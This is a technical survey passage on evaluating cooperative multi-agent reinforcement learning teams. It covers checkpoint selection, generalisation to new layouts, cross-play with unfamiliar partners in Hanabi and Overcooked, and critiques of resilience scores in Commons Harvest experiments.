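The best settings for each task raised return by 52.6% on average and robustness by 34.8%. These percentages are relative to the default training's improvement over an untrained model, so they can be very large on a task where the default barely learned anything. It usually helped to give the critic a higher learning rate than the policy, to increase exploration in the PPO methods, and to use Leaky ReLU, a small change to the function that each artificial neuron computes. GAE (which estimates how much better an action was than expected) and PopArt (which rescales the critic's targets) are standard in many PPO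 implementations, but both did harm on average.

Some of this advice depends on the task or on the other settings. Letting agents share one network hurt performance on average across the 18 tasks, but on the StarCraft map 3m, MAPPO's return was 18.6 with sharing and 11.6 without. Leaky ReLU and removing GAE each helped as the only change, but both had negative weights in a regression on the best combinations of settings, while the higher critic learning rate stayed beneficial. For a new task, these findings are best treated as a list of settings to try.

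The result about checkpoints is more directly useful for comparing teams. Robustness kept changing after the normal return had levelled off, so two checkpoints from the same plateau can have the same return but different robustness. Li and colleagues tested a rule they call early stopping, which saves the checkpoint with the highest sum of normal return, robustness and performance after a restart. This improved robustness by 13.6% on average and normal return by 2.9%, compared with saving the final checkpoint.

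Part of that gain comes from selection alone, because the rule picks the checkpoint using the same measures used to report the gain. As with any best checkpoint, the evaluator should score the selected one again on new episodes, preferably also under a kind of change that was not used to select it.

Checkpoints saved along the plateau are also candidates for an equivalence test, and the evaluator can run the same perturbations on each without training anything new. If robustness varies as much between checkpoints of one run as it does between two teams, the difference between the teams may only reflect when training happened to stop.

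### New layouts and network topologies

Noise and slipping wheels disturb a task the team already knows, but a new layout may require a different plan. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for V2X Resource Allocation*, studied layout changes with pairs of vehicles that share four radio channels. Each agent chooses a channel and a transmission power. Agents on the same channel interfere with one another, and the amount of interference depends on the vehicles' positions, or topology. The scores are returns scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and a strong solution found by search gets 1.

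Wang and colleagues trained and tested eight learning methods on one topology, where the methods averaged about 0.98 with four agents and 0.92 with 16. They then trained the methods on tens of thousands of topologies and tested them on nine others. The average fell by 23 percentage points with four agents, 40 with eight and 59 with 16.

Such a fall can mean that a policy handles the topologies it trained on but not new ones, which is a failure to generalise. Or it can mean that training never produced a policy that handles so many different topologies, which is a failure to fit. (Wang and colleagues call the ability to fit varied topologies "robustness", which isn't how the word is used here.) The total loss is the sum of the two:

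$$J_{\text{single}} - J_{\text{new}} = \left(J_{\text{single}} - J_{\text{varied}}\right) + \left(J_{\text{varied}} - J_{\text{new}}\right)$$

$J_{\text{single}}$ is the return of policies that are each trained and tested on one condition. $J_{\text{varied}}$ is the return of a policy trained on many conditions and tested on conditions from its training, and $J_{\text{new}}$ is the same policy's return on conditions outside its training. The first bracket measures the failure to fit the training conditions, and the second measures the failure to generalise to new ones.

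To estimate $J_{\text{varied}}$, Wang and colleagues added the nine test topologies to the training set and trained two of the methods again with 16 agents. IDQN is the independent version of DQN. Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, provide a similar comparison for StarCraft-style battles in SMAX, where what varies is the enemy's strategy:

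| | One condition | Varied, seen in training | Varied, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, IPPO | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Vehicles, IDQN | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| SMAX battles, MAPPO and QMIX (win rate) | Nearly 1 | About 0.6 | About 0.2 |

For the vehicles, nearly all the loss seems to come from a failure to fit. But adding nine topologies to about 60,000 was a weak test. If each episode drew one topology at random, IDQN, which trained for 30,000 episodes, probably never trained on about half of the nine. IPPO, which trained for 100,000, would have trained on each one fewer than two times on average. Neither had much chance to do better on the nine than on new topologies. Training on just the nine, then on 100, then on 1,000, would show more clearly how many topologies a single policy can handle.

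In the battles, the gap between win rates of 0.6 and 0.2 is a failure to generalise. The earlier drop from nearly 1 to 0.6 is harder to interpret, because the near-perfect win rate is against the default opponent only, and the others may be tougher. Training a separate team against each opponent would show whether they are. Kim and colleagues also gave MAPPO a component that infers from past observations which kind of opponent it faces, but this only slightly narrowed the gap between seen and unseen opponents.

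More varied training data can help a policy that fails to generalise, but it may do nothing for one that can't fit the data it already has. The vehicle agents did better when each saw less. The 59-point loss occurred when every agent saw the full state. When agents saw only their own channels, their message queue and the interference they had just received, the average score with 16 agents rose by 28 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the full state, about 20 times larger, made the useful information harder to find. Recurrent networks brought no significant improvement, so memory probably wasn't the reason.

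The kind of variety in training matters too. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), PPO trained on one warehouse layout had a success rate of 34.3%. Adding a second layout raised it to 57.9% with the same amount of experience. When the first layout was instead combined with three conflict-heavy ones, the success rate was 9.7%. Each result comes from a single seed, so the size of these differences is very uncertain.

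### How much of this applies to sparse reward

Most of the evidence on robustness comes from continuous control. The traffic-light and power-grid tasks give constant feedback, and the vehicles earn reward for their data rate at every step. Li and colleagues describe the rewards in their tasks as sparser and more variable than those in standard simulated-body benchmarks, but none of these tasks has only a single reward at the end. Their default networks also have no memory. The study therefore provides little evidence about teams like the two robots, where a perturbation can corrupt an agent's memory. One missed observation may lead a robot to believe for the rest of the episode that it has searched a cell when it hasn't.

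The battle experiments come closer, since the agents have a partial view and the win rate scores each battle as all or nothing. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) adds noise to the enemy positions that agents observe on a StarCraft map during testing. Its methods train agents for a mismatch between training and testing, and the user sets the size of that mismatch. A small setting improved the win rate under noise, but a large one made the policies too cautious, and the win rate fell again. An owner therefore needs some idea of how strong the disturbance will be, both to choose a training method and to decide which part of a robustness curve matters. However, agents in these battles usually train on a shaped reward, so the experiments don't fully test sparse-reward learning either.

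The laser game in *Certifying cooperation* is a better match for changed layouts. Agents have to reach exits on a grid, and one agent may need to block a laser so that another can pass. Blocking earns no reward in itself. On unseen layouts that agents could solve without helping each other, training on 500 layouts instead of one raised the average share of agents that got out from 30.8% to 81.0%, and the whole team succeeded in up to 78.8% of attempts. On layouts that required help, at most 29.4% of agents got out, and the whole team succeeded in at most 0.4% of attempts.

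That result also shows a limit of robustness testing. In a further experiment on layouts that required particular kinds of help, teams succeeded 332 times in 15.75 million evaluations. When teams almost never succeed, their success rates can barely fall, so adding noise or wheel slip can't distinguish them. An evaluator needs a version of the task that both teams complete fairly often without perturbation.

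Some existing environments are suitable for these tests. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) generates new Overcooked kitchens by taking the walls from five standard layouts and moving the pots, plates and ingredients, while keeping the essential objects within reach. Lee and colleagues' simulator can change the units and terrain between episodes and has bushes that hide enemies from view. An evaluator could use it to combine partial views, sparse reward and unfamiliar battles in one test.

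## Pairing agents with teammates they were not trained with

Replacing a teammate can hurt a team's performance more than noise, slipping wheels or new layouts, even if the new teammate is just as skilled. This is because agents that train together also settle choices that the task leaves open, which a new teammate may have made differently. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) call a set of mutually compatible strategies a convention. Their example is driving on the right. Driving on the left works equally well, but only if everyone does it.

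Self-play means testing agents with the teammates they trained with, and cross-play means testing them with agents from other training runs.

### Four equivalent corners

Suppose two agents get a reward of 1 if they finish an episode in the same corner of a square map, and 0 otherwise. They can't communicate or see each other. At first, both choose corners at random. If they meet in the north-east corner a few times, the reward makes both slightly more likely to go there, so they meet there more often, and eventually they always do. A training run with a different random seed may settle on the south-west corner instead.

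Every pair that trained together scores 1.0. If each run settles on a corner at random, agents from different runs meet one time in four and average 0.25. More generally, if a share $p_c$ of runs settles on corner $c$, the expected cross-play score is

$$\sum_c p_c^2$$

A method that picks the same corner in 70% of runs and each of the other three in 10% would score 0.52. Its agents would less often meet a partner who goes to a different corner, but they would be no better at dealing with one.

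### Filling in the cross-play matrix

The evaluator trains $R$ runs, freezes the policies and lets agent 1 from each run play with agent 2 from every run. The average return of agent 1 from run $i$ with agent 2 from run $j$ goes in cell $X_{ij}$. For four runs of the corner game, the matrix might look like this:

| Agent 1 from | Run 1 (NE) | Run 2 (SW) | Run 3 (NE) | Run 4 (NW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
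| Run 1 (NE) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Run 2 (SW) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Run 3 (NE) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Run 4 (NW) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores and the other cells hold the cross-play scores:

$$\overline{\text{SP}} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i} X_{ii}, \qquad \overline{\text{XP}} = \frac{1}{R(R-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} X_{ij}$$

Here they average 1 and 0.17. The evaluator should publish the whole matrix, because the cross-play average, like the mean over training runs, can hide complete failures. Sriraman and colleagues group runs with similar rows, which would put runs 1 and 3 together and reveal their shared convention.

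**Roles.** Agents often have different jobs or starting positions, so both $X_{ij}$ and $X_{ji}$ need testing. Suppose a method always produces robots that search both wings of the building and meet in time, but agent 1 takes the left wing in half of the training runs and the right wing in the others. When we pair robots from runs with opposite assignments, both search the same wing and succeed at most half the time, so the cross-play average is at most 0.75. If training assigns the roles at random in each episode, as Sriraman and colleagues suggest, every agent learns both jobs.

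With three or more agents, the evaluator can replace one member, which is closer to repairing an existing team, or draw every member from a different run, which is closer to forming a team of agents that have never worked together.

Cross-play needs more than two training runs. Two runs of the corner game agree by chance a quarter of the time, and cross-play between them would then look perfect. Rare conventions, like rare failures, also take many runs to find. If a convention arises in 10% of runs, it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

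The cells also aren't independent. Ten runs fill 90 off-diagonal cells, but in the corner game $X_{ij}$ always equals $X_{ji}$. Treating the 90 cells as independent gives a standard error of 0.046, but the true value is 0.065. One run that is incompatible with all the others affects 18 of the 90 cells. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, recommend using each run in only one pairing, so that ten runs give five independent results for a two-agent task. That makes the error estimate valid but leaves most of the matrix unused. A reasonable compromise is to average all the cells, then recompute the average with each run left out in turn to see how much it varies (the jackknife).

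**Shared code and settings.** Runs that differ only in their seed use the same network design, hyperparameters and order of actions in the program's list. If the program breaks ties in favour of the first corner on its list, every run may choose that corner and score 1.0 in cross-play. Another developer's program might list the corners differently, so its agents might choose a different one.

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested how much differences in code matter for Other-Play, a training method that discourages arbitrary conventions. They trained 22 versions of the program with eight seeds each on Yokai, a cooperative game that researchers have proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. They discarded the 11 versions with poor self-play scores, so that weak play wouldn't be mistaken for incompatibility. Among the rest, cross-play averaged 4.89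 within a version and 4.85 between versions. This supports the usual practice of varying only the seed, but the study covers one game and a method designed to prevent incompatible conventions. An evaluator who expects partners from other developers should still include some agents trained with different code.

### Hanabi: similar scores, incompatible teams

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, gave a clear early demonstration in a complex game. In Hanabi, the five card colours are interchangeable, so a team can invent a private code in which a blue hint means "discard your first card". Other-Play prevents this by relabelling the colours differently for each player in every training episode. It maximises

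$$J_{\text{OP}}(\boldsymbol{\pi}) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\right]$$

where $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged. A code that depends on blue then fails in training, because one player's blue may be the other's red.

In the corner game, Other-Play would rotate the map differently for each agent. The agents would then have no way to agree on a corner, so they would score only 0.25 even in self-play. But if the map also had a meeting point in the centre worth 0.9, they would learn to go there and score 0.9 with any partner trained the same way. Ordinary agents would keep choosing corners, scoring 1.0 with their own teammates and 0.25 with others. Anyone ranking the methods by self-play return would pick the ordinary agents.

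Hu and colleagues started from SAD, the strongest learning method for Hanabi at the time. They also tested it with an auxiliary task (AUX), in which agents learn to predict whether a card is playable. They trained 12 models per method, using three seeds for each of four network designs, and ran 10,000 two-player games per pairing. The maximum score in Hanabi is 25.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
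|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD + Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD + AUX | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD + AUX + Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The cross-play scores differ by almost 20 points, although the self-play scores differ by at most 0.16. In one mixed SAD pair, an agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Other-Play left some private codes in place, since agents could still use a hint of any colour as a signal. This partly explains why leaving out the worst model raised the cross-play score of SAD with Other-Play from 15.32 to 18.28.

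Forkel and colleagues later found that ordinary IPPO can do even better with a larger bonus for random actions during training. The bonus discourages an agent from committing to one of several equally good options. After training, the agent takes its most probable action. In two-player Hanabi, teams trained with a small bonus scored 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play, while teams trained with a bonus five times as large scored 24.48 and 24.45. With four players, teams trained with the small bonus scored 24.59 in self-play but 0.31 in cross-play, and those trained with the larger one scored 24.34 and 24.10.

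The two-player result is a particularly clear example of what average return can hide, because the learning method and network are the same and only one setting differs. The 15.45 is imprecise because there were only four runs per setting, but the same pattern appeared with three, four and five players. The remedy didn't work in Yokai, where the bonus needed to make runs compatible was so large that the agents barely learned the game.

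### Is it the convention or the situation?

A mixed pair can also fail without any conflict of conventions. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *OvercookedV2* with a game in which one agent sees a cat or a dog and presses a button, which lights one of many numbered bulbs. Whichever button it presses, the bulb's number is odd for one animal and even for the other, so its partner could guess the animal correctly with anyone. But agents trained in self-play see only a few of the bulbs lit and fail when a new partner lights a different one.

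They found that much of the difficulty in the original Overcooked is of this kind. For each kitchen, they trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and ten more in self-play that started from situations collected from mixed pairs. No agent ever trained with a partner from another run, so agents from different runs could not develop a shared convention.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Ordinary cross-play | Varied starts, self-play | Varied starts, cross-play |
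|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage of states, not coordination, causes most of the gap. That is convincing for Forced Coordination, where the gap shrank from 61 points to 8. In Coordination Ring, the cross-play score doubled but a gap of 71 points remained, so conventions may still matter there.

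Their new version, OvercookedV2, hides the recipe from one cook, so the other has to communicate it. In one kitchen, the informed cook can press a button that reveals the recipe for a small penalty, but teams trained in self-play avoid the penalty by inventing signals, such as placing an ingredient on a certain counter. These teams scored 154 in self-play and −55 in cross-play, where mixed pairs often delivered the wrong dish. Varying the starting states raised the cross-play score only to −17. Other-Play reached 4, and Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with a population of other agents, reached 46 but scored only 64 in self-play.

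An evaluator can look for the cause of a failure by stopping a mixed pair shortly before it fails and letting each original team continue from that state. If either original team also fails, the situation was probably unfamiliar to that team. If both succeed, a clash of conventions is more likely. Memory complicates this test because the original partner wasn't present for the earlier part of the episode. High action-action coupling may also indicate a convention, but only testing with a new partner shows whether the team depends on it.

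*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, October 2026) reports results from a game very close to the four corners, in which two agents must pick the same one of five cards. IPPO was perfect in self-play but fell to chance in cross-play, and Other-Play stayed at chance in both. The paper's own method, MATE, lets each agent see which objects its partner is attending to and trains both to focus on the same one. It scored 0.872 in self-play and 0.823 in cross-play. The comparison is uneven, since the other methods had no view of the partner's intended choice. But seeing the partner's attention wasn't enough by itself, because a version of MATE without Other-Play's relabelling still fell to chance with new partners.

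In an OvercookedV2 kitchen where one cook has to infer the recipe from the other's actions, IPPO scored higher than MATE in self-play (168 to 143) but lower in cross-play (104 to 132). MATE led a version of IPPO with a large bonus for random actions by only 7 points, well within the uncertainty. Other-Play scored 117 in these experiments, against 47 in Gessler and colleagues' experiments, and Benintendi and colleagues attribute the difference to centring each agent's view on itself.

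### People as teammates

Agents from other training runs are a convenient substitute for people, but they may share habits that people don't have, so good scores with them don't guarantee good scores with people. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game of Hanabi with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The members averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, even though the self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their seed.

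In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) studied how agents and people work together in Overcooked. They count an interaction as a "constructive interdependence" when one player's action makes the other's possible and contributes to a finished soup, as when one cook puts an onion on a counter and the other cooks it. Merely passing an object back and forth doesn't count.

In Counter Circuit, where either cook can make soup alone, agents trained with two methods, COLE and HSP, both earned a return of 120 in self-play. COLE's agents averaged 10.23 constructive exchanges, while HSP's averaged 1.82. The lower count isn't a fault in itself, since working separately earned just as much. But the difference became important with a scripted partner that kept putting onions on the counter for the agent to collect. COLE's return fell to 36 and HSP's to 0.

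The study also recruited 36 people, five of them for a pilot. In Counter Circuit, the agents failed to take up between 70% and 98% of the exchanges that people started. Return and constructive interdependence were weakly correlated there (0.19), compared with 0.81 in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make soup alone. The stronger correlation is largely due to the kitchen's layout, because three onions and a plate must cross the counter for every soup. The best teams in Forced Coordination had almost exactly one constructive exchange for every 5 points, or four per 20-point soup.

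Simulated people can also give the wrong ranking. In Counter Circuit, HSP earned 160 and COLE earned 100 with a model trained to imitate human players, but with real people HSP averaged 41 and COLE averaged 76. Biswas and colleagues give no error bars for these averages, so the reversal is uncertain, but it is still a good reason to check simulated partners against real ones. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely test whether cross-play rankings hold with people, and describes a planned study with 100 participants.

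Standard sets of partners at least make results comparable. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) host human-like Hanabi partners on a controlled system instead of releasing them. *JaxAHT* (2026) supplies varied teammates for foraging, Overcooked and Hanabi, and no training method in its benchmark was consistently best.

### Teams that always stay together

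If two robots always work together and their policies are frozen after training, their performance with other partners is mostly irrelevant. A private convention can even be an advantage for such a team. In three-player Hanabi, Other-Play scored 23.98 in self-play, while a version of *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) that uses no conventions scored 20.52. In cross-play, Other-Play scored 17.36 and Off-Belief Learning scored 20.41, but an owner who never mixes teams would sensibly prefer the method with the higher self-play score.

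Whether a cross-play failure matters for a fixed team depends on its cause. Failures caused by different conventions don't affect a team whose members always stay the same. But a mixed pair may also fail because one partner arrives two steps late and creates an unfamiliar situation, and the same thing could happen in the original team if a slipping wheel delays one of the robots.

The objection fails once the team's membership can change. A broken robot can safely be replaced with a copy that runs the same policy, but not with one from a new training run. If a company retrains its corner-game agents from scratch, installs the new version on half of a large fleet, and pairs the robots at random, half the pairs will mix the two versions. Those mixed pairs meet one time in four on average, so the fleet's expected success rate falls from 1 to 0.625, although both versions score 1.0 in self-play.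 Even a team that was supposed to stay fixed changes if a teammate breaks down during an episode.

Using copies of one model doesn't create a shared convention unless the copies learned to work together. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, gave language models a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and can either signal with a light for free or pay to reveal the animal. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" for a cat, so it coordinated well with itself, but GPT-5.2 took the same signal to mean a dog. When the prompt said its partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 paid to reveal the animal in about 5% of cases instead of 75%. In the remaining cases it turned the light on for both animals, so the signal carried no information.

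An owner who plans to replace one robot at a time can train the new robot with the remaining robot's policy frozen, so that the new one has to learn the existing convention, and then test that pair on new episodes. This doesn't require a full cross-play matrix. If the owner retrains both robots, they should also test each new robot with each old one before installing the update in stages.

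## Disrupting an episode and measuring recovery

When a teammate breaks down halfway through an episode, the others have to carry on from the situation it leaves behind. The team's owner will want to know how much performance it loses and whether it recovers. Researchers call the ability to recover "resilience", but they use the word for three quite different tests.

### Three tests called resilience

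One test asks whether a finished team can complete its task from a bad position. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li and colleagues let a perturbation push the team into an unusual state, remove the perturbation, and start a new episode from that state with frozen policies. Resilience is the expected return from there:

$$J^{\text{resilience}}(\boldsymbol{\pi}) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{U}}\;\mathbb{E}_{s_u \sim \rho_u}\left[\,G \mid \boldsymbol{\pi},\, s_0 = s_u\right]$$

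Here $u$ is a perturbation, $s_u$ is a state it leaves behind, and $\rho_u$ is the distribution of such states. Recovery differs from robustness in that the perturbation has already ended. A team can be good at one and bad at the other. For example, it may cope with almost any starting position but fail under steady sensor noise.

With partial observability, the evaluator should save and restore each agent's recurrent memory along with the environment state. Agents normally start a new episode with blank memories, which would erase any false belief left by a sensor fault.

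In *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024) disrupt an episode while it is running and track how the group responds. They define cooperative resilience as a group's ability to anticipate, prepare for, resist, recover from and transform in the face of events that threaten its joint welfare. In practice, they measure how far the group's welfare falls below its undisturbed level, and for how long.

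In the third test, the environment changes while the agents go on learning. Keren, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2022), in *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent AI*, call a group $C_K$-resilient if

$$\mathcal{U}(M') \geq C_K \cdot \mathcal{U}(M)$$

for every changed environment $M'$ that differs from the original $M$ by no more than $K$. $\mathcal{U}$ is the group's total discounted reward, so $C_K$ is the share of its performance that the group is sure to keep. Their experiments use a milder version, the average share kept over randomly changed environments. This test suits a system that will keep training after deployment. It tells the owner of a frozen team very little.

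One of their results comes close to comparing teams matched on return. In a simulated city, taxis that couldn't communicate earned 141.35 before a large change to the city, and taxis that had learned to exchange signals earned 140.15. After the change, the silent taxis kept 27% of their performance and the signalling taxis kept 38%. However, the standard deviations over eight repeats were 17 and 15 percentage points, so the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors. Earnings before the change also varied too much to establish that the two teams started out equal.

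Keren and colleagues also warn that a group that does nothing useful can get a high score, and suggest reporting its original performance too.

### A score for recovery

To score a disrupted episode, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues need two curves. The performance curve $P(t)$ follows some measure of welfare, such as the number of apples left, during the disrupted episode. The reference curve $R(t)$ follows the same measure without the disruption. The score is

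$$J = \frac{t_i + F\,\Delta t_f + G\,\Delta t_r}{t_i + \Delta t_f + \Delta t_r}$$

- $t_i$ is the time of the disruption.
- $\Delta t_f = t_f - t_i$ is the length of the decline, where $t_f$ is the time at which performance is lowest.
- $\Delta t_r = t_r - t_f$ is the length of the recovery phase, where $t_r$ is the time by which the group should have settled. It need not have recovered fully.
- $F$ is the area under the performance curve during the decline, divided by the area under the reference curve over the same steps.
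- $G$ is the same ratio for the recovery phase.

(In this formula, $J$ and $G$ are not the expected return and the return of one episode, as they are elsewhere.) A score of 1 means that the group did as well as it would have done undisturbed. The denominator is simply $t_r$, so the formula is equivalent to

$$J = 1 - \frac{(1-F)\,\Delta t_f + (1-G)\,\Delta t_r}{t_r}$$

If the reference curve is constant, the numerator is the total performance lost, measured in steps of normal performance. $J$ therefore depends on the size of this loss, but not on when or how it happened.

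Suppose a disruption at step 100 is followed by a 20-step decline and an 80-step recovery phase, and normal performance is 1 throughout. Team X falls steadily to 0, then climbs back to 1 in 16 steps and stays there. Team Y falls only to 0.8 but never improves.

| | Team X | Team Y |
|---|---|---|
| $F$ | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| $G$ | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Steps of normal performance lost | 18 | 18 |
| $J$, disruption at step 100 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
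| $J$, disruption at step 20 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Lowest level | 0 | 0.8 |
| Steps from disruption to full recovery | 36 | Never |
| Level at the end | 1 | 0.8 |

Team X collapses and then recovers completely, while Team Y does neither, yet both get the same score. Because the score is an average over time, it can hide the difference it is meant to measure.

The score also depends on when the disruption happens and on the choice of $t_r$. Moving the disruption from step 100 to step 20 lowers both scores from 0.91 to 0.85, even though the teams respond in the same way, because every step before the disruption receives the full score. Extending the original test by 100 steps raises Team X's score to 0.94 and lowers Team Y's to 0.87. Two scores are comparable only if the disruption time and $t_r$ are the same for both.

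The depth of the drop, the time to recovery and the recovered level are clearer when reported separately. The time to recovery should be defined so that a brief lucky spell doesn't count as recovery. *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sets both a maximum time for agents to return to optimal actions and a minimum time for them to sustain those actions. An evaluator could similarly count a team as recovered if it returns to 95% of its undisturbed level within 50 steps and stays there for 20. The typical recovery time should be reported with the share of episodes in which the team recovers.

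### Combining several disruptions

When an episode contains more than one disruption, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues combine the scores of successive disruptions in a way that rewards improvement:

$$\frac{J_1 + J_2}{2}\,\bigl(1 + J_2 - J_1\bigr)$$

They then limit the result to between 0 and 1. Under this rule, a group that scores 0.8 after both disruptions gets 0.80, but a group that scores 0.6 and then 0.8 gets 0.84. Whenever the first score is above 0.5, doing slightly worse on the first disruption raises the total. An evaluator can avoid this by listing the scores in order.

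Finally, they combine the welfare measures using the harmonic mean, which falls sharply if any one of them is low. With scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.25, the ordinary mean is 0.81 and the harmonic mean is 0.57. The harmonic mean is a sensible choice if all the measures matter, but readers still need the separate scores to know which one was low.

### A later formula with mismatched units

Two later papers from the same group print a different formula. They are Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, and Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*. Both define the failure profile as

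$$\mathrm{FP} = \int_{t_i}^{t_f} \frac{P(t)}{R(t)}\,dt$$

with a matching recovery profile RP, and then put FP and RP in the places of $F$ and $G$. But $F$ was a plain ratio, and FP is a ratio added up over time, so it is measured in steps. Multiplying it by $\Delta t_f$ gives steps squared, which the formula then adds to $t_i$, measured in steps.

In the example with a disruption at step 100, the printed formula would give an undisturbed team a score of 34.5 instead of 1. Team X would score 30.3 and Team Y 27.9. The error is probably in the printed formula and not in the calculations, because the 2025 paper says that a score of 1 matches the baseline, and the average scores in the 2026 paper are below 1. Dividing each integral by its duration corrects the formula.

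The repaired version still differs from the 2024 one when the reference curve varies, because it averages ratios instead of dividing totals. Suppose the reference is 10 apples at one step and 1 at the next, and the disrupted group has 5 and 1. Dividing the totals gives $6/11$, or 0.55, while averaging the ratios gives 0.75. The average of ratios gives extra weight to steps where the reference is low, and it becomes unstable when the reference is close to zero. Anyone reusing the score should state which version they calculated.

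### Commons Harvest with learning agents and language models

All three papers test groups in versions of the apple-eating game Commons Harvest in which a tree that loses its last apple is gone for good. This makes recovery easy to study, because a group that overreacts to a shortage can turn it into a permanent collapse.

In 2024, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues compared agents trained with PPO to agents controlled by the language model GPT-4. In nine scenarios, they removed each apple with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and did this once, twice or three times per episode, always leaving at least one apple on each tree. Resilience generally fell as the removals became larger and more frequent. It fell further for the GPT-4 agents, which tended to harvest quickly until the trees were gone.

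In three more scenarios, two bots arrived, harvested greedily for a while and left. This time the GPT-4 agents scored higher than the PPO agents in all three. After the bots left, the PPO agents' apple supply kept changing at the same rate as before, while the GPT-4 agents' supply moved back towards the course it would have followed without the bots. Which type of agent did better therefore depended on the disruption, just as robustness to noisy sensors doesn't guarantee robustness to unreliable actions.

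The comparison between the two types isn't quite fair. The bots moved only half the time in the GPT-4 version, and the GPT-4 agents took turns instead of moving simultaneously. Each type was also measured against its own undisturbed behaviour, so a type that did poorly when undisturbed had an easier reference to match.

With a removal probability of 0.3, the PPO agents scored higher after three disruptions than after two. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that the score rises when agents grow more tolerant of disruptions. But these agents had feed-forward networks, so after training they could not remember an earlier disruption. The rule for combining disruptions could produce the increase by itself. Chance could also produce it, because each curve averages only five episodes.

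### Human groups

The 2025 study compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents, with and without communication. People exchanged short voice messages, and the GPT-4 agents sent texts of up to 50 words. A greedy bot harvested throughout every episode, and apples disappeared on the same nine schedules, which varied in frequency and severity.

Human groups were more resilient than GPT-4 groups in every setting, and communication helped the human groups only a little. The GPT-4 groups' resilience fell sharply as the scenarios became harder when they couldn't communicate, but held up well when they could, until the removals were both frequent and large. Human and GPT-4 groups had similar scores on a satiation index, which is based on how long each agent goes between apples. But the GPT-4 groups tended to exhaust the apples by the end, while the human groups usually left some, so the index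 alone would have missed the most important difference between them.

People then played a version four times as long, in which apples grew back more slowly. They finished with about a quarter of the maximum number of apples but around 60% of the trees, which suggests that they often spared a tree's last apple. With communication, every resilience score was above 0.79. The researchers left out the GPT-4 groups because those groups had used up the apples within 250 steps even in the easier version.

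To make the groups comparable, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues measured them all against one shared baseline, built from the median behaviour of the four types of group. This removes the advantage of having a poor reference, but the score then reflects general skill as well as recovery. A group that always keeps plenty of apples can lose a third of them, never get them back, and still be above the shared baseline. An evaluator should report how each group compares with both its own undisturbed episodes and the shared baseline.

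The order of the scenarios is another problem, because every group played them from easiest to hardest. Both people and GPT-4 agents could apply what they learned in earlier scenarios to later ones. The human groups' scores could have stayed steady because harder disruptions didn't affect them, or because practice made up for the extra difficulty. Playing the scenarios in random order would separate these explanations.

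### Consumption and collapse

In the 2026 study, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tried to train agents to be resilient. They recorded 500 episodes of agents acting at random, ranked the episodes by resilience score, and fitted a reward function that gives higher totals to higher-ranked episodes. They then used PPO to train agents on a mixture of this learned reward and the usual reward for eating apples. The agents could see the whole environment, so the study doesn't cover partial observability.

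In a small world with two agents and one tree, the researchers removed apples, slowed their growth and made one agent move at random for 150 steps, all in the same episode. Agents trained on the mixed reward ate the last apple in 13.2% of 500 episodes, much less often than agents trained in other ways. The mixed-reward agents also ate more apples and kept the tree alive longer than agents trained with QMIX, but their resilience scores didn't differ significantly from QMIX's.

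The results from a larger world, with four agents and three trees, allow a closer comparison:

| | Mixed reward | PPO, usual reward | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples eaten | 22.93 | 16.74 | 14.51 |
| Average episode length (limit 2,000) | 1,923 | 1,450 | 760 |
| Episodes in which an agent ate the last apple | 6 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
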